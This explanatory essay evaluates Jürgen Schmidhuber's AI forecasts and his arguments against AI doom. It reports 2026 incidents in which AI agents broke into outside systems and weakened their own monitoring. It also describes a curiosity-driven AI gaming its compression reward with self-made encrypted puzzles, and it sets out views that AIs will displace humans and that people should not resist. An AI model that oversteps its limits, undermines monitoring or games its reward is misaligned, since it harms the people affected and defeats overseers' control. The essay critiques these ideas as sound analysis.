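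His predictions about methods have fared less well. In 2006 he expected the theory of provably optimal problem-solvers to converge with practical learning programs, especially recurrent networks such as LSTM, which process a sequence one step at a time. LSTM was very successful in the 2010s, but the leading language models mostly use the Transformer, a design published by Google researchers in 2017 that can process all the words of a training text in parallel. Optimality proofs played little part in these models' design. Companies first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, whereas Schmidhuber thought a true AI would begin by inventing its own experiments out of curiosity. Later training is somewhat closer to his vision, because models try many solutions to a problem and are rewarded for the good ones.

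Schmidhuber replies that the key ideas date from his lab's work in 1991, when he published the fast weight programmer, in which one neural network learns to set the connection strengths of another. He regards it as an early Transformer. It is mathematically equivalent to one simplified version of the Transformer, though most leading models use a different form. This is a serious argument about who had the idea first, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. In his 2006 survey of the most promising practical methods, he recommended LSTM and evolved recurrent networks and did not mention fast weight programmers.

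### Robots and platforms in the 2020s

Schmidhuber (2020), in *The 2010s Our Decade of Deep Learning Outlook on the 2020s*, predicted that AI would move from games and online advertising into factories, machines and robots. He expected this wave to be much bigger than the last, because production is a much larger part of the economy than marketing. He had a commercial interest in the prediction, since his company NNAISENSE worked on industrial AI.

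The decade has three years left, so the deadline for this prediction has not passed. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and many companies' plans include robots. But so far the big AI boom of the 2020s has been in software that writes text and code. Even Sakana AI, which he now advises, still described physical AI as the future in September 2026.

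In the same outlook he called it "absurd" to think that big platform companies would dominate AI because they had so much user data. He argued that a baby becomes intelligent by experimenting with the world, not by downloading data from Facebook. The leading models did not learn like babies, but of the three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026, only Google started with a large consumer platform. Public text was enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to get started without one.

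The platforms did keep an advantage in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, as 翁 reports. Schmidhuber did not define dominance, so his forecast is too vague to score. It could be judged right by who makes the best models, or wrong by who controls the most computing power.

Schmidhuber expects falling prices to solve this problem. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said that a data centre worth $500 billion today would be worth only $50 billion in five years, and that everyone would own cheap, powerful AI. Epoch AI's figures show computing power per dollar recently growing 49 percent a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $68 billion after five years, which is not far from his figure. But cheap access to today's AI would not give everyone the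 best AI available then. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than prices are falling, so the largest buyers could stay well ahead.

### How others judged his dates

Some LessWrong readers found the 2011 interview overconfident. One, who used the word "Schmidhubristic" when talking to other AI people, thought Schmidhuber would be taken more seriously if he avoided comments like those in the interview. Another thought Schmidhuber just liked to present his research in its "sexiest light". A third suggested that AI researchers tend to expect success within a few decades because they consider only the techniques they already know. Someone else replied that this bias did not seem to affect Schmidhuber much, and that people who studied the field more closely tended to expect AI sooner.

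One sceptical reader put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2150, reasoning that it needed three to seven fundamental innovations and that these came roughly once every 25 years. He gave a jump to superhuman intelligence within days a probability of 0.1 percent. He also named as a milestone a program that could generate images of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people, which then seemed "impossibly distant". Image generators reached that milestone little more than a decade later. His doubts about a sudden jump have held up so far, but he badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

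Schmidhuber's dates for human-level AI were not unusual. Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs Deep Learning Singularity*, reported that Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's power by 2020 and AI to reach at least human level by 2030. In a 2015 TED talk (transcript on Amara), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a survey of AI experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. Schmidhuber's 2017 estimate of the "next few decades" covers much the same period.

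Agreement with experts is weak support, however. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found no sign that forecasts of when AI would arrive were converging, or that experts' dates differed from those of non-experts. They also cited Schmidhuber's 2040 Omega point as a forecast that readers must study carefully to work out what would count as success.

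In 2026 experts still gave similar dates, but for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happened this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups answered in April and May, several months before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

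## AI in space and his case against AI doom

Schmidhuber expects the most capable AIs to leave Earth. His optimism about AI depends partly on this forecast, because he thinks AIs seeking matter and energy will find far more of both in space.

### From the solar system to the visible universe

In his January 2012 talk in Lausanne, Schmidhuber said that his daughters, born around 2000, could expect to live to 2100. He said they would spend a substantial part of their lives in a world where the smartest things were the artificial brains of a robot civilisation. He added that this civilisation would "presumably" spread through the solar system and beyond, since space is "hostile to humans but nice to robots".

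In June 2017, no longer saying "presumably", Schmidhuber told the AI for Good summit that AIs would cover the entire galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. TelecomTV reported him saying that "it is going to start in this century". In his TEDx talk that year, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*, he said trillions of self-replicating robot factories would spread in a growing bubble and fill the galaxy with senders and receivers, and AIs would then travel by radio from one to the next. He expected this new type of life to colonise the rest of the universe after that. His 2020 outlook put the move into space after 2030.

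In later versions of the forecast, Schmidhuber estimates how long AI will take to fill the visible universe but no longer says when the expansion will begin. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2018, he said it would take no more than a few eons, proposing "eon" as a name for the universe's present age of 13.8 billion years. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, he estimated a couple of tens of billions of years (Schmidhuber, 2024).

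| Date | How far AI spreads | When it starts | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Solar system and beyond | Unclear, though the robot civilisation emerges before 2100 | No figure |
| 2017 | The galaxy, then the visible universe | This century | A few hundred thousand years for the galaxy, no figure for the universe |
| December 2018 | The visible universe | No date | A few times 13.8 billion years |
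| November 2024 | The visible universe | No date | Tens of billions of years |

Only the claim that expansion will start this century has a deadline that people alive today might see. The forecast isn't due until 2100, and a reasonable test is whether machines away from Earth have by then built working copies of themselves from local materials.

Schmidhuber is right about the resources, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. His travel times are more doubtful. The far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light-years away, so reaching it in 300,000 years would mean averaging a quarter of the speed of light, including stops to build factories. At its present speed, Voyager 1 would take more than a billion years. Radio doesn't help with the first journey, because a receiver has to arrive before anyone can send it an AI.

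In the 2017 TEDx talk, he said there was plenty of time to reach all the visible parts of the universe within the limits of physics, which conflicts with standard cosmology. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even a signal sent today at the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 17 billion light-years. The visible universe extends about 46 billion light-years in every direction, so roughly 95 percent of its volume is out of reach.

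Schmidhuber's forecast of expansion through the galaxy also raises the question of why no earlier civilisation has already done it. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, which is long enough to fill it tens of thousands of times over. Schmidhuber told Fridman that as a boy he wondered whether AI civilisations occupied the huge voids between clusters of galaxies. He gave that up when he learned that gravity explains the voids. Later he considered whether dark matter might be civilisations that use their stars' energy very efficiently, but that made it hard to explain why our own galaxy still had visible stars. He now finds it plausible that we are the first, at least within the few hundred million light-years that we can reliably observe. He may be right, but the sky would look just as empty if expansion were much harder than he thinks.

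### Computers in orbit

Companies have started to put AI hardware in space. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip, and Google announced plans to test its own AI chips on two satellites by early 2027. The University of Oxford's discussion programme *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* held a session in June 2026 on the economics and sustainability of orbital data centres.

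Satellites are attractive for the reason Schmidhuber gives: in the right orbit, they have sunlight almost all the time. But every chip still comes from a factory on Earth, and people build the rockets that launch every satellite. A self-replicating factory would have to mine raw materials, refine them, make precise parts and assemble them into another factory that could do the same. Even if it imported only chips, its growth would still depend on how many Earth could send.

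No such factory exists even on Earth, where there are air, water and technicians to repair it. In the BBVA talk, Schmidhuber said AI in the physical world was "not working well at all", and that no robot could come to your house and fix the wiring. Orbital data centres are some evidence that the energy in space attracts people who build AI, but they are very little help in predicting when machines could sustain themselves on that energy without people.

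### Companies sell AI that people want

Schmidhuber's first argument against AI doom is commercial. He told the BBVA audience that about 5 percent of AI research was about weapons and 95 percent was about making human lives easier. He argued that companies want to sell AI and people buy only what they think is good for them, so there is "a tremendous bias in humankind towards good AI". He cited no source in the talk for the 95 percent figure, which he had also given The Guardian in May 2023.

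One objection is that a small share of bad uses may do most of the harm. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, around the time he left Google, said it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Schmidhuber agrees that nobody can prevent malicious uses, because he says there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions about what is good for them. He worries more about hydrogen bombs, which could wipe out most of civilisation within two hours. But he was comparing the bombs with the AI weapons expected soon, which are much less capable than the AIs he predicts.

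A more serious problem is that customers can judge a product only by what they see of it. They may also want things that are bad for them, as Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2017 when he joked that AI research was making people "more addicted to their smartphones".

Schmidhuber expects societies to handle AI as they handled airbags. An airbag occasionally kills someone, but regulators made airbags mandatory once statistics showed that they saved far more lives than they took. He said the same would be true of AI "in every application". This approach relies on failures that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to count, so regulators could not use it for the risk of human extinction.

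The events of 2026 weaken the commercial argument, because companies with strong commercial reasons to build agents that did what customers wanted still produced agents that did things nobody wanted. Several leading companies reported that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests or had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

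The agents in these incidents mostly went too far with tasks that people had given them, so the incidents are not evidence that AIs already seek power for its own sake. They are also not a test of Schmidhuber's arguments about space and curiosity, which concern AIs with long-term goals of their own.

Schmidhuber himself distinguished in 2024 between AIs that are tools and AIs that set their own goals, and said that AIs without that freedom will not become as smart as those with it. If he is right, companies competing to build the smartest AI will be under pressure to let it set its own goals. The market might then keep the tools friendly while also producing AIs to which his argument about market pressure no longer applies. His case against doom from those AIs depends on what he thinks they will want.

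### More resources in space than on Earth

Schmidhuber has argued since at least 2017 that AIs with their own goals will go where most of the resources are. He says the rest of the solar system gets two billion times as much solar energy as Earth. An AI that wanted to build as many robots as possible would have little reason to fight people over such a small planet.

But Earth's resources are the nearest. The mines, power stations and chip factories are all here, and an AI leaving Earth would need them to build its first rockets. People would have to live through the period before an AI civilisation had the asteroids, even if Earth became negligible to it afterwards.

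Abundant resources in space also don't guarantee that the AIs would leave Earth its share of sunlight later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compared Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he won't give it to you just because you ask. Machines collecting the Sun's light would likewise need a reason to leave a gap for Earth.

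One could reply that AIs would give up so little by sparing Earth that even a slight concern for people would be enough. That is a reasonable hope, but it changes the argument, because people's safety would then depend on the AIs' concern for them, and someone would have to make sure the AIs had it.

### Fascinated by life, until they understand it

Schmidhuber gives a reason for AIs to care about life on Earth, at least for a while. He told Fridman in 2018 that they would be scientists, fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation. Once they understood life, they would lose interest in it, as anyone does with things they understand, and pay more attention to one another. He called this "protection through lack of interest".

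An AI's fascination can't protect anyone after it fades. Indifference doesn't protect them either. People who build a road are rarely interested in the ants in its path, but the ants die anyway. Even a fascinated AI could study a few samples, or keep detailed records and let the originals disappear.

His confidence that AIs will be curious comes from his own research. In the 2012 talk he described a machine that stores everything it has observed in as compact a code as it can. When it discovers a new regularity, it can store the same observations in fewer bits, and the saving is its reward:

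reward = L(before) − L(after)

L is the length of the code for the observations, before and after the discovery. The formula gives no reward for pure noise, which nobody can compress, or for a pattern the machine already knows. A machine that maximises this reward should therefore keep looking for things it doesn't yet understand but can learn. Schmidhuber says this explains science, art and humour.

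Yudkowsky objected after Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to Yudkowsky's later account on the website Arbital, Schmidhuber had proposed this kind of reward as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with this goal would get more reward by manufacturing its own discoveries. It could build a device that encrypts a very regular string with a secret key, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key.

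Suppose the string is a million zeros. Once encrypted, it looks like noise and takes about a million bits to store. After the AI learns a key of perhaps 256 bits, it can store the whole string as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes at most a few thousand bits. The AI gets a reward of nearly a million bits without learning anything about the universe. The device can then encrypt the string with another key. The rewards would keep coming because a real AI, unlike one with unlimited computing power, could not work out each key in advance.

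Such an AI would satisfy Schmidhuber's formula without any interest in life, and it might want Earth's matter to build more devices. Designers could add other rewards, as Schmidhuber does with his robots, which also receive pain signals when they hit obstacles. But then people's safety would depend on how well the designers chose those rewards, and the argument was appealing because curiosity alone was supposed to make AIs interested in life.

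### Rivals and survivors

The AIs Schmidhuber imagines would mostly be concerned with each other. In the Fridman interview he described trillions of different kinds competing in niches that quickly appear and vanish. He argues that rivalry arises mainly among beings with similar goals, so AIs would have little rivalry with people.

But beings with very different goals can still need the same things. People have driven many species to extinction without sharing any of their goals, usually because people wanted the land. AIs and people would both need energy and materials, and at first they would need them in the same place.

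Schmidhuber's own earlier view makes this worse. In a 2011 email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that attempts to ensure there would be "only provably friendly AIs" seemed doomed. He expected that once someone published a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give it many different goals, some of them in conflict with human ones. He was not claiming that nobody could build a friendly AI. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals helped their AIs multiply. As for which values are good, he wrote that "the survivors will define this in hindsight".

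If AIs compete like this, one that leaves Earth's resources to people risks letting its rivals take them. The advantage to those rivals might be trivial once most industry is in space, but it could be decisive at the start. His 2011 argument is therefore a reason to doubt the peaceful indifference he described in 2018.

A LessWrong reader noticed another difficulty at the time. Schmidhuber seemed to believe both that an AI might improve itself enormously within days and that no single AI would take over. Someone replied that it depended on the speed, since the world is large and an AI without physical means might meet practical obstacles. The reply is fair, but it is much easier to imagine many AIs competing if progress is slow.

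### "You can't really stop that arms race"

In the BBVA talk, Schmidhuber said the great powers would all keep developing AI because each feared that the others would gain an advantage. He had told The Guardian in 2023 that nobody could stop it internationally, since countries have different goals.

This may be true, but it isn't reassuring. Hinton also thinks it is far too late to stop AI, and according to WNYC Studios' radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he is scared of it. Another LessWrong reader accepted Schmidhuber's warning about self-improving AI with arbitrary goals, but was shocked that he hadn't concluded that whoever finds the recipe for such AI shouldn't publish it. People who can't stop a technology may still be able to delay it or make it safer.

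Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* that Bengio's outlook had improved "by a big margin" because of his own new safety research. Bengio is relying on a technical fix, whereas Schmidhuber is relying on what he expects AIs to want when people no longer control them.

### Does he reject doom, or call it something else?

When the 2011 interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, Schmidhuber answered "Low for the next few months". That forecast was correct, but almost nobody would have disagreed with it, and it didn't cover the decades in which he expected superhuman AI. He added only a guess that AI risks were less predictable than other threats to human existence, such as advanced nanotechnology.

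In 2024 a member of the BBVA audience asked whether people should fear losing control of a self-aware AI. Schmidhuber said he didn't have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He then explained at length how a robot that models the world comes to model itself, and why he thinks such machines have been conscious since 1991, but he did not return to the question of control.

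He is much clearer that people will lose their leading position. In 2012 he told listeners to see humankind as a stepping stone towards greater complexity and to "be content with that little role". In 2017 he said that we would not remain "the crown of creation", but that there was beauty in being part of a grander process. In 2024 he said that people on Earth would carry on inventing enjoyable "luxury jobs", which mostly involve dealing with other people, and would not mind that smarter beings were pursuing their own interests elsewhere.

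So he rejects the idea that AIs are likely to exterminate humanity, but he accepts that they will displace it. Doom as usually defined also includes permanent disempowerment. People would be disempowered in this sense if AIs decided how much of the planet to use, even if people kept their homes and their luxury jobs. Schmidhuber doesn't say who would make such decisions, so his forecast is compatible with a future in which people still govern Earth and with one in which they survive only because AIs haven't needed the space yet.

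Schmidhuber also judges success differently from most people who worry about doom, whose concern is what happens to human beings. He told Fridman that if we are the first intelligent civilisation, we matter much more, because we might "mess it up". By that standard, the great failure would be for intelligence never to spread through the universe.

### Who shares his optimism

VoiceRank, a site that summarises podcasts, quotes Schmidhuber as saying that some people who wrote the open letters warning about AI "are just seeking attention". This may be true of a few, but it doesn't answer their arguments, and he has professional reasons to want AI research to continue.

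Others have shared his lack of alarm. One researcher whom the LessWrong interviewer approached in 2011 replied anonymously that AI could in principle take over the world, but that people were much more likely to destroy themselves by other means first. This is close to Schmidhuber's point about hydrogen bombs. Yann LeCun, Schmidhuber's opponent in the dispute over credit, also dismisses the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. LeCun expects engineers to build machines that stay under human control, but Schmidhuber does not expect the smartest ones to.

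Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is closer to Schmidhuber's view. In a 2023 talk on "AI succession", he argued that people should prepare for AIs to take over the leading role and not resist it. Both are optimistic about a future that many of their critics would call doom.
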